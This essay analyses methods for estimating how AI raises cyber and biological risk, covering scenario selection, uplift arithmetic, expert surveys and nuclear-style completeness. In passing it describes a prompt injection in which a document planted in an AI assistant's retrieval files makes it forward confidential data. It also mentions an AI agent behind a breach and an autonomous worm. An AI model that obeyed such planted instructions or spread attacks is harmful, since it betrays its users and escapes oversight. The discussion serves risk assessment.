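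It is unknown whether the nine scenarios account for most of the risk. Murray and colleagues wanted to cover "a good proportion of common and impactful attack types", but had to keep narrowing each scenario to make it possible to estimate. For example, one ransomware model covers small firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million and the other covers large firms with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion, so both leave out a company with $100 million in revenue and any company above $1 billion. Both models cover only break-ins through a public web application. In scenario 3, buyers could use the stolen logins for many purposes, but the team counted only their use in ransomware attacks.

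Murray and colleagues acknowledge choosing depth over breadth, but they don't give even a rough estimate of the share of cyber losses that the nine models represent. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models cover most of those losses or a few per cent of them.

The nine scenarios cover all five attacker levels, but only five of the 20 possible pairings of attacker level and target group. Hobbyists, small crews and criminal syndicates attack only financially attractive or data-rich organisations, OC4 institutions attack only infrastructure, and OC5 units carry out only espionage. The fourth target group, transport and emergency services, has no scenario. Three sectors on the US list (dams, food and agriculture, and nuclear facilities) don't appear by name in any of the four groups.

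The papers give specific reasons for two of the 15 empty pairings: hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure and typically don't attack well-guarded defence targets. Only the four general principles account for the other 13, so their omission is close to unexplained. Some look like serious gaps. The Colonial Pipeline attackers were a criminal ransomware gang, so criminals attacking energy infrastructure would easily pass the test of historical prevalence. State-backed theft from financial firms also has a long record but no model.

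Removing near-duplicates helps a small set of scenarios cover more kinds of attack, but it can make the summed losses too low. If ten similar attacks each cost $1 billion a year and the analyst models only one, the total will be 90% too low unless the analyst multiplies the result by ten. This is true even if the modeled attack represents the others well.

### Seven rises, two falls and one panel of people

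With the best AI of autumn 2025, the expected loss rose in seven scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The invoice scenario rose the most. The estimates were significantly higher again when the team assumed a future AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks they used, Cybench (40 hacking-competition problems) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them). The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Frontier models have improved so much since then that the higher estimates are probably the better guide to late 2026.

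The two falls are odd because the team had kept only scenarios where they expected AI to help the attacker. In each case, either that expectation or the estimate was wrong, at least for the AI of 2025. Murray and colleagues give two possible explanations. AI tools at that level might hinder skilled attackers by misleading them or slowing them down, or the falls might be a side effect of how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

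That side effect can reverse a result. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team fits a curve with mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the low end, m the most likely value and b the high end. Suppose the baseline estimate is 4, 10 and 100 attackers, which has a mean of 24. For attackers with AI, an estimator raises the most likely number to 12 but gives a range of only 6 to 18, so the mean falls to 12. The expected loss halves because the long upper tail has disappeared, even though the estimator believes that AI attracts more attackers. Murray and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing in both scenarios where estimated risk fell, so neither is good evidence that AI reduces risk.

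The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted estimated the effect of AI for a single scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, make the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the output for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of the rise in total risk was in places more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists elsewhere, the other eight models understate the uplift. The gap might also vary between scenarios, which would make even the ranking of the nine unreliable. A developer would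 probably use such a ranking to choose which scenarios to model more carefully, and could neglect a dangerous one because the simulated experts' estimates for it were too low.

### New kinds of attack within twelve months

Murray and colleagues prefer to model historically common attacks, arguing that new kinds will matter little over 12 months. They published both papers in December 2025, so that period is now ending.

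The Hugging Face breach involved a new type of attacker, an AI agent. RAND's scale classifies attackers by their people, skills and budgets, so an AI system that nobody directed to attack doesn't clearly fit on it. By November, OpenAI was also rating its newest models Critical for cybersecurity, its level for qualitatively new routes to severe harm.

None of this refutes the defence, which concerns the share of the risk. A famous breach can be a tiny part of a year's losses, and ordinary fraud and ransomware could easily have caused nearly all of the damage in 2026. Testing the claim would require sorting the year's losses by whether each attack fitted an older pattern. But the events of 2026 do make it hard to reuse the argument for 2027. If losses from new kinds of attack start at 5% of the total and triple every year, while all other losses grow by 20% a year, the new attacks' share rises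 to about 12% after one year and about 25% after two.

The defence is also weaker when the models are used to forecast risk as AI improves, which Murray and colleagues present as one of their purposes. New attacks were left out because they wouldn't matter much yet, but the published estimates include one for an AI that solves both benchmarks completely, and an AI that capable might make such attacks possible.

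Attacks that have never happened also pose a technical problem, because their baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools, going after the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Tripling zero attackers gives zero, so an analyst has to estimate an absolute number without a baseline to work from. Murray and colleagues say that threats nobody has imagined yet need a different approach.

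### Starting from records of misuse

Rodriguez and colleagues analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with records of major incidents and breach investigations. From these they selected their seven attack types, based on how common and severe each attack is and how likely it is to benefit from AI. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, skill or money from attackers, and tested how well an AI model could do the work at those stages.

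Using severity as a criterion improves on SaferAI's four principles, which make prevalence explicit but not severity. The real data also help, because the scenarios then reflect what attackers want from AI as well as what researchers imagine they want. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access after a break-in, all of which AI could help with.

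Each of the 12,000 instances is an attempt to use AI for some task, and many of the published examples are mundane, such as creating fake company profiles or fixing a character-encoding problem in a file-sharing tool. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe the same data as "AI-powered cyber incidents", which could lead readers to think that AI made 12,000 attacks possible.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe their misuse dataset as the activity of known state-linked hacking groups on Gemini, Google's own AI model. It therefore omits groups that Google hasn't identified and those that run openly available models on their own machines, where no company can monitor them. Attackers also soon stop asking a model for help it can't give, so a log from before March 2025 reflects what AI could do then. An attack type that becomes practical only with a better model will look rare in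 that log.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the framework, the company called it "the most comprehensive evaluation of its kind", covering every phase of an attack and a wide range of threats. Covering every phase is useful, but a test suite can follow phishing from the first research on a victim to the final theft without testing for sabotage of a power grid. SaferAI's researchers took their attack types from the framework's list, so similarities between the two sets of scenarios aren't independent evidence that either set is right.

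### Starting from a map of hazards

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system rather than the historical record, which is no help with attacks that haven't happened. Its framework, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, sorts the possible sources and endpoints of harm into four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access and surroundings, and the parts of society or nature it could affect. It then divides these categories through four further levels of detail, down to individual hazards.

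An assessor takes these properties one at a time, imagines each at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The assessor then looks at pairs, because two properties that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Finally, the assessor traces each pathway forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to its possible causes.

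This can reveal attacks that a prevalence filter would probably miss. In one of their examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant later retrieves the document during ordinary work, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider. The attacker needs no malware or stolen password. None of SaferAI's nine models includes an attack on an AI system.

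The difficulty is the number of possibilities. A hypothetical set of 50 properties would give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and describe their method as structured sampling. For groups of three or more, they recommend using catalogues of known and imagined threats rather than working through every combination. Murray and colleagues call the result a systematic "but potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios, which seems fair.

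Broad coverage also makes the estimates less precise. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and defend this by preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They let their categories overlap so that assessors are less likely to miss something. This is sensible when looking for risks, but one attack can appear in several categories, so an assessor has to remove the duplicates before adding up the estimates. Their tool ends with a report card that combines the estimates for all the risks an assessor looked at, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the risk of the whole system.

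The methods would work better in sequence than as alternatives. Analysts could use a broad map to find candidate scenarios, use incident data to judge which ones attackers are already pursuing, and reserve the labor-intensive nine-expert process for the few where a better estimate might change a decision. Candidates that don't get a detailed model should still get a rough range, because leaving them out treats their risk as zero, which is often further from the truth than a guess that is off by a factor of ten.

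### How much weight each scenario carries

To get from a few modelled scenarios to a whole domain, an analyst needs to know how much of the baseline loss each scenario accounts for. Write w for that share and u for the scenario's uplift as a factor. Then, for attacks that already exist,

domain uplift = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ

In a hypothetical case, cyberattacks cost $100 billion a year without AI. The modelled attacks account for 40% of this, and AI multiplies their cost by 1.5, from $40 billion to $60 billion. The total cost of cyberattacks with AI also depends on how AI affects the unmodelled attacks, which make up the other 60%.

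| Uplift in the unmodelled 60% | Losses with AI | Domain uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | $60bn + $60bn = $120bn | 1.2 |
| 1.5 (same as modelled) | $60bn + $90bn = $150bn | 1.5 |
| 3 | $60bn + $180bn = $240bn | 2.4 |

The models are identical in all three rows. Anyone who applies the models' factor of 1.5 to the whole domain is assuming the middle row, usually without noticing. Reporting only the modelled total gives $60 billion, which is less than the domain's total cost before AI.

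Selecting scenarios by expected uplift pushes these two figures in opposite directions. Suppose the same $100 billion comes from ten kinds of attack costing $10 billion each. AI triples the cost of three, raises the cost of four by 20% and leaves three unchanged, so the true total with AI is $90 billion + $48 billion + $30 billion = $168 billion, an uplift of 1.68. An analyst models only the three that triple, and models them accurately. Extrapolating their uplift to the whole domain overestimates the total at $300 billion, while adding up only the modelled scenarios underestimates it at $90 billion.

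This selection works well when a decision depends only on the harm that AI adds. In the example, the three modelled attacks account for $60 billion of the $68 billion that AI adds, so leaving out the others does little damage. But the analyst has to predict which attacks AI barely affects before modelling them, and SaferAI's two surprising falls show that such predictions can be wrong. If the analyst wrongly expects AI to give an attack little uplift, that attack is never modelled, so modelling can't reveal the mistake.

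The same arithmetic applies when a regulator uses one scenario to test a limit for a whole class of scenarios. Murray and colleagues suggest scaling the limit down according to how the modelled scenario relates to its class, but they don't explain how to work out that relation.

Suppose ransomware costs $5 billion a year, the limit is $10 billion, and the modelled scenario accounts for 5% of ransomware losses. The scenario is then given 5% of the limit, or $500 million. If AI raises the scenario's losses by half, from $250 million to $375 million, they stay within that limit. But if AI also triples the other 95% of losses, ransomware as a whole costs about $14.6 billion and exceeds the $10 billion limit. Scaling the limit this way works only if uplift is about the same across the class, and a scenario's share of past losses is not evidence that it is.

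The formula gives new kinds of attack no weight, however much damage they do, because their baseline share is zero. An analyst has to add them as a separate dollar amount. A leak term could serve a similar purpose inside a single model, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero.

Each attack's share of the total also changes, because attackers switch to the attacks that AI makes cheapest. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and it is well known that a fixed basket doesn't account for this kind of switching. If two attacks each cost $100 to carry out and AI cuts the cost of one to $20, the average cost in a fixed basket falls by 40%, but attackers who all switch to the cheaper attack save 80%. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket, which helps if the updates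 are frequent enough.

SaferAI could start estimating the missing weights from figures it already has. Murray and colleagues estimated a yearly baseline loss in dollars for each of the nine scenarios, and they cite estimates of total cybercrime damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Dividing the scenario losses by that total would give only a rough share, because estimates of cybercrime losses vary widely and the scenarios may overlap. But it would still show whether the nine models represent roughly half of the losses or roughly 2%.

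## Estimates built on one scenario: lone-wolf epidemics and computer worms

SaferAI's nine cyber models are supposed to represent a whole domain. An analyst can instead study one scenario in much more depth and estimate how much extra harm it would cause if AI gained a certain ability. Because the estimate covers only that scenario, the analyst doesn't have to show that the scenario is typical or that it accounts for most of the risk.

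People can easily misquote an estimate for one scenario as an estimate of a broader risk. Someone quoting "The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone-wolf attack might rise to 1%" might shorten it to "AI might raise the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic to 1%". The second sentence also covers states, organised terrorist groups and laboratory accidents, none of which the analyst estimated.

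GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, has published two detailed estimates of this kind, one about epidemics and one about computer worms.

### Why lone wolves, and why epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". The paper defines a lone wolf as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti's table of possible threats lists five kinds of attacker, five kinds of biological agent, four ways of obtaining an agent and four routes to harm. Of the 400 possible combinations, many of which make no sense, his model covers two: skilled and unskilled individuals who make an epidemic virus themselves and release it on purpose.

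He chose epidemics because of their severity. Recorded bioterrorist attacks, which mostly used agents such as anthrax and ricin, killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Such attacks would have to happen more than ten times a year and kill over 100 people each to cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. The average epidemic kills about 300,000 people, so raising the annual probability of one by half a percentage point adds 1,500 expected deaths a year.

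Righetti chose lone wolves because they would currently fail, and AI can't add much to the chances of people who would probably succeed anyway. One assessment he cites gives novices a 0–5% chance of making such a pathogen today, compared with 40–50% for a somewhat capable group.

The second choice excludes anthrax. A US government office estimated in 1993 that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, which is as severe as many epidemics. Righetti leaves out such an attack because it would probably take a group with more resources than a lone wolf has. He says that anthrax and state weapons programmes need separate analysis, and that his result "might be better seen as a lower-bound" for the total biological risk. But his title refers to bioterrorism in general, so someone who reads only the title and the headline figure will miss the restriction.

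### Six parameters

Righetti multiplies six quantities to get expected deaths per year. The table gives his central values, with an arrow where AI changes them.

| Parameter | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
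| Share of those who would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The AI scenario assumes two test results. In a controlled trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In a second trial, it helps graduates write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Righetti assumes no safeguards because he wants to show their value.

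With those capabilities, the annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02–1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15–13%). Annual deaths rise from 2,000 (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). Much of the uncertainty is common to both cases, so the heavy overlap between the intervals doesn't make the rise itself doubtful. If epidemics are deadlier than Righetti thinks, for example, both death tolls go up.

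The planning capability has no visible effect on its own parameter, which stays at 26% for graduates. Righetti assumes that once AI makes the laboratory work easier, the people who get through it are less exceptional and more likely to fail at the next stage, and that better planning roughly offsets this.

Willingness, by contrast, doubles for everyone without a PhD, on the grounds that more people will try something if they expect it to work. Without that doubling, the central values would give an annual probability of about 0.7% with AI. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from a guess about motives, which no test of an AI model measures. The evidence for this parameter is also some of the weakest. Righetti compared estimates based on past biological plots, assassination attempts on US presidents, the prevalence of extreme beliefs and a survey, and they differed by orders of magnitude.

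### Why the deaths don't multiply out

Righetti's central values reproduce his attack probabilities but not his death estimates. At baseline, they give about 20,000 PhDs, 52,000 graduates and 52,000 others who could carry out an attack. Multiplying each group by its willingness to try gives a 0.8% chance of an attempt each year. If a fifth of attempts succeed, the chance of a successful attack is 0.16%, close to his 0.15%. (The third row of his table labels that fifth as the share "caught or otherwise stopped", but his text and totals treat it as the share who succeed.) However, 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, nearly twice the 2,000 he reports. With AI, 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000, and he reports 14,000.

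The mismatch arises because the 2.5 million is a mean and the 2,000 is a median. Righetti draws the death toll from a lognormal curve, which has a long tail on the high side, with 90% of the values between 100,000 and 10 million. Half of the values are below 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics raise the mean to about 2.7 million. He runs 100,000 simulations and reports the middle result, which those epidemics barely affect. With a median toll of 1 million, the baseline calculation gives 1,500 deaths a year, much closer to his figure of 2,000.

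Adding up several scenarios requires the mean of each. Suppose ten scenarios each have a 10% chance of causing 100,000 deaths in a year and a 90% chance of causing none. The medians are all zero and add up to zero, but the expected total is 100,000 deaths. If Righetti's simulated results are roughly lognormal, his intervals imply means about four times his medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. An analyst who used the median of 14,000 deaths with AI in a total would then leave out about three-quarters of the expected deaths from a scenario that the model includes.

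Righetti also converts the 12,000 added deaths into about $100 billion a year, using the US government's value of $8.75 million per life, and argues that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At $3 million per life, one of the alternatives he lists, the total would be $36 billion. The comparison is odd at either value, because OpenAI's definition concerns how bad an event would be. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet it however unlikely it was.

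### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model in spring 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians had the annual probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti reads this as broad agreement, and the reviewers do broadly agree with him on the size of the risk. However, they had read a draft with his reasoning, which he acknowledges could have anchored them.

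They agreed less about uplift. The median expert put annual deaths at 5,000 at baseline and 7,000 with AI, a 40% increase, while Righetti's own estimate rises sevenfold. Several reviewers declined to raise the willingness parameter, and one called raising it "too speculative". The exercise was meant to estimate how much AI adds, so this disagreement deserves more attention than the similar totals.

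### Adding virus discovery

Righetti then supposes that AI, or some other tool, also helps people identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. This doesn't let any more people make a virus, so the number of capable people stays at 981,000. But he raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

| | Baseline | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps with virus discovery |
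|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Annual deaths | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| 90% interval for deaths | 146–35,000 | 1,200–305,000 | 4,000–985,000 |

The last death toll, which Righetti rounds to 50,000 in his summary, is nearly four times the one before it. If he had left out the third capability, he would have reported an increase of 12,000 deaths a year instead of 50,000. The attacker, motive and type of weapon are the same in both cases, so even a tightly defined scenario can omit most of the harm if one capability is missing. A developer who tracked only the probability of an epidemic would hardly notice the difference, because almost all of it comes from how severe the epidemic would be.

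The median expert's estimate rose even more, from 7,000 to 68,000. One reviewer disagreed, arguing that vaccine developers could move faster if they knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start.

Capabilities and motives also multiply each other's effects. In Righetti's model, annual deaths stay below 10,000 if only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million. If both rise, annual deaths exceed 100,000. An analyst who tested each change separately might dismiss both as modest and miss most of the combined effect.

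### Worms that damage data

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI could add to the damage from worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and made victims' data unusable. They put the cost at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and think worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry and NotPetya were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks in history, yet none of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios is about a worm.

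Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because one step seems much harder than the rest. An attacker needs what they call an "elite exploit", code that can take control of a widely used kind of system without the victim doing anything. In 2017 a group leaked exploits of this quality from the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms. If AI could write such exploits, many people would probably be willing to use them. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms.

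This estimate also lists its exclusions, which include worms that take over computers for use in other attacks, clog networks, steal secrets, damage physical equipment or change their own code after release. Like SaferAI's cyber models, it counts only economic damage, so it omits geopolitical consequences.

For each of five classes of attacker, based on the same RAND scale that SaferAI used, Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability that the class is able to launch such a worm by the probability that someone in it would be willing to. They call the result pᵢ. Then

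expected damage from the first attack = (1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) × damage per attack

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. With two classes at 20% each, that chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage is $3.6 billion a year. The formula counts only the first major attack in a year because that attack would affect later ones, by prompting better defences or inspiring copycats.

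The AI scenario assumes that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled solo hackers to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. But the formula treats each class as a single attacker and multiplies one capability figure by one willingness figure, so the result here can't exceed 25%. If ten such hackers were willing and each had an independent 25% chance of being able, the chance that at least one could attack would be 94%. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

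Their model estimates the added damage from the first attack at roughly $1–10 billion a year. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate outcomes directly. The median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled with AI, and expected damage from all data-damaging worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This direct damage estimate is larger than the model's partly because it includes every attack in the year and the damage that would have happened without AI. The two estimates are easy to confuse because they come from the same report and concern the same kind of worm.

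The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second, only four of them experts. But Halstead and Righetti kept their own estimates out of the briefing, so this survey is a better check than the one for the epidemic model.

Several assumptions raise the worm estimate. Its default scenario is that developers release the AI model for anyone to download, with no safeguards, and its formula for added damage assumes that defenders gain nothing from the same technology. Because the estimate leaves out defences as well as other attacks, it can't serve as a lower bound on cyber risk. Righetti's phrase "lower-bound" needs a similar caveat, because his biological figures also assume no new safeguards.

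The scenario has become more plausible since the survey. The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% mark in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach the 25% mark.

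Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) describes one of the excluded types, a worm that University of Toronto researchers built around AI agents. It looked for different weaknesses as it spread, and within a week it had exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network without human involvement. Such a worm may not need an elite exploit, so it could bypass the bottleneck on which the GovAI model depends. It was much slower than WannaCry, which did its damage in about seven hours before its kill switch stopped it. Still, defenders can't stop an adaptive worm by patching a single flaw, and the GovAI estimate doesn't include one.

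### Asking for the whole outcome

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of an outcome without choosing a scenario. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. These estimates include epidemics caused by lone wolves, terrorist groups, states and careless laboratories, in whatever proportions each expert had in mind.

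A newer survey from the institute followed a trial of practical laboratory skills. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had described studies in this field as often speculative or limited in method, and the trial supplied some of the missing evidence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% finished all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had mid-2025 AI models, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 77 forecasters had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. After they saw the results, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

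| | Righetti | Williams and colleagues | Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it | Deliberate release by one to five people | Any human cause | Any human cause, including accidents |
| Minimum size | 10,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Period | A year at the current baseline | 2028 | 2028 |
| Probability before the AI condition | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.3%, later 0.2% |
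| AI condition | Laboratory and planning help for graduates | AI matches top virologists on a test | 25% of novices succeed with AI, 5% without |
| Probability if the condition holds | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Subtracting Righetti's 0.15% from the 0.3% does not give the risk from states, groups and accidents, because the two figures come from different people with very different beliefs. The difference in minimum size matters little, since about 95% of the epidemics on Righetti's curve kill more than 100,000 people. But in Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The forecasters who had predicted the trial best ended up at 0.10%, which is less than Righetti's figure for lone wolves alone, so subtracting his figure from theirs would give all other causes combined a negative probability.

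Righetti considers his 0.15% close to the 0.3% and suggests that laboratory accidents may explain part of the gap. He lists the 1977 influenza pandemic as a possible accidental release, whereas terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen, so accidents could matter a great deal. The similarity of the two figures is weaker support than it looks because Righetti was an author of the earlier study and used its responses as evidence for several of his parameters. He says, however, that he did not know the study's median for the overall risk when he made his own estimate.

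The AI conditions can't be substituted for one another either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. On practical work, however, forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did in the trial.

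The later panel was surveyed after April 2025 but started from 0.3%, whereas forecasts should have moved towards 1.5% by then if that figure had been a reliable guide. The panels had different members, and some forecasters may have been counting on safeguards. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also blocked misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders. Or forecasters may have decided, once AI had passed the written test, that passing it mattered less than the experts had supposed. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't settle how much current AI helps.

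## Completeness and the risk that was not modelled

A forecaster who gives a single probability for all human-caused epidemics can allow for causes that nobody has written down. An analyst who adds up the probabilities of individual scenarios can do this only by including an allowance for the missing ones. Nuclear engineers have argued since the 1970s about how large that allowance should be, and AI risk modellers now face the same problem.

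For practical purposes, a risk model is complete if no missing pathway would change the total risk enough to change a decision. A model can therefore be complete for one decision but not for another. Nine cyber scenarios might be enough for a hospital to decide what to fix first, but far too few for a regulator to judge whether cyber risk as a whole is below a limit. Other definitions are possible. In *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) reviewed one of the oldest uses of scenario analysis and found no consensus on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive.

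### Known and unknown omissions

A known omission is a pathway that someone considered but did not quantify, whether or not they gave a reason. An unknown omission is a pathway nobody thought of. Analysts can usually give at least a rough range for a known omission, but they can only estimate unknown omissions as a group.

NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk analysis, treats completeness as a source of uncertainty separate from the model's structure and input values. If analysts know about a gap, they can extend the model or calculate an upper bound on the missing risk to show that it is too small to matter. For unknown gaps, the Commission relies mainly on safety margins and independent layers of protection, which can work even against an accident that nobody predicted.

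Analysts know about many of the gaps in their risk models. John Garrick co-wrote the 1981 paper that defined risk as a set of scenarios. In a conference speech, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He thought nuclear analysts already knew how to make their assessments more complete but often didn't do so because regulations didn't require it. He wanted them to cover accidents that affect several reactors at once, failures of roads and power lines around a plant, and the process of recovering from an accident.

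AI developers have more unknown gaps because they have much less experience to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues list how to identify events with no historical precedent as an open problem. They also repeat a warning that taxonomies of AI risk can give a misleading sense of completeness. The length of a list gives little idea of how much is missing from it.

### A row for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick responded to an objection to nuclear risk studies. Critics argued that the number of possible accidents is infinite, so even a careful analyst's list will leave some out, and critics will always worry about those. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list will be incomplete, but not that nobody should therefore build reactors, because every alternative to a reactor also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too.

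Kaplan and Garrick added one more row to the table of scenarios, called "other", which contains everything not listed elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete, although the analyst still knows nothing about what the new row contains. They argued that the row is useful because the analyst must now estimate a probability for the unlisted scenarios instead of vaguely worrying about them. There is always at least one piece of evidence about that probability, which is that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet. If it had, the analyst would have listed it.

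Bayes' theorem shows how much that evidence is worth. Imagine an analyst who initially expects an unlisted type of accident about once in 100 reactor-years, with beliefs that follow an exponential curve around that average. After T reactor-years without such an accident,

expected frequency = 1 / (100 + T)

American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975, so the estimate falls to one in 300. A second analyst who started at one in 20,000 would move only to one in 20,200. The two would still disagree by a factor of 67 after seeing the same evidence, so a short record without accidents does very little to establish how often rare events happen.

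The record is even less informative for AI. Kaplan and Garrick assumed that experience from similar plants would carry over, but AI developers release more capable models every few months. If last year's model couldn't break out of a sandbox, the fact that it never did so is almost no evidence about this year's model.

The "other" row also never shows any past incidents, because analysts give each surprise its own row once it happens. A fairer test is to count how many of the past decade's serious incidents matched no scenario that analysts had listed beforehand.

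### What the 1975 reactor study left out

The best-known test of completeness is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They used event trees, which follow a fault forwards through a plant's safety systems, and fault trees, which trace a system failure back to its possible causes. The team estimated that each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts. The Commission calls the study the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

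Rasmussen's team admitted in their summary that they could not prove they had considered every accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the risk. Their best argument was that an accident, however it started, could release a large amount of radioactivity only if the fuel melted, and engineers understood what could make it melt.

Few AI pathways have such a bottleneck, and an adaptive worm might not need the elite exploit that is the bottleneck in GovAI's estimate. Even a real bottleneck limits how harm can happen but not how often, because each unlisted cause of melting would still add to the frequency.

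About 90 organisations and individuals submitted some 1,800 pages of comments on the draft WASH-1400 report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) shows what happened to several of the gaps they found.

| Possible cause of an accident | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Large electrical fires, like the one at the Browns Ferry plant | Considered in the draft without a number; the final report added one, with little effect on the results |
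| Explosions near a plant | Screened out, because most sites had no significant potential for large ones |
| Ageing equipment | Left out; the team warned against applying the results beyond the first 100 plants, expected within five years |
| Faults that quality checks had missed | No separate estimate, because historical failure rates already included them |

After all these comments, the estimated chance of a core melt fell only from 6 to 5 in 100,000, which is some evidence that the team hadn't missed much, at least among accidents. Reviewers also found it easier to correct a number than to supply a missing one. For example, the draft included earthquakes, so seismologists could compare its figure with newer work, and the final report raised the estimated likelihood of strong earthquakes by a factor of 20 to 50.

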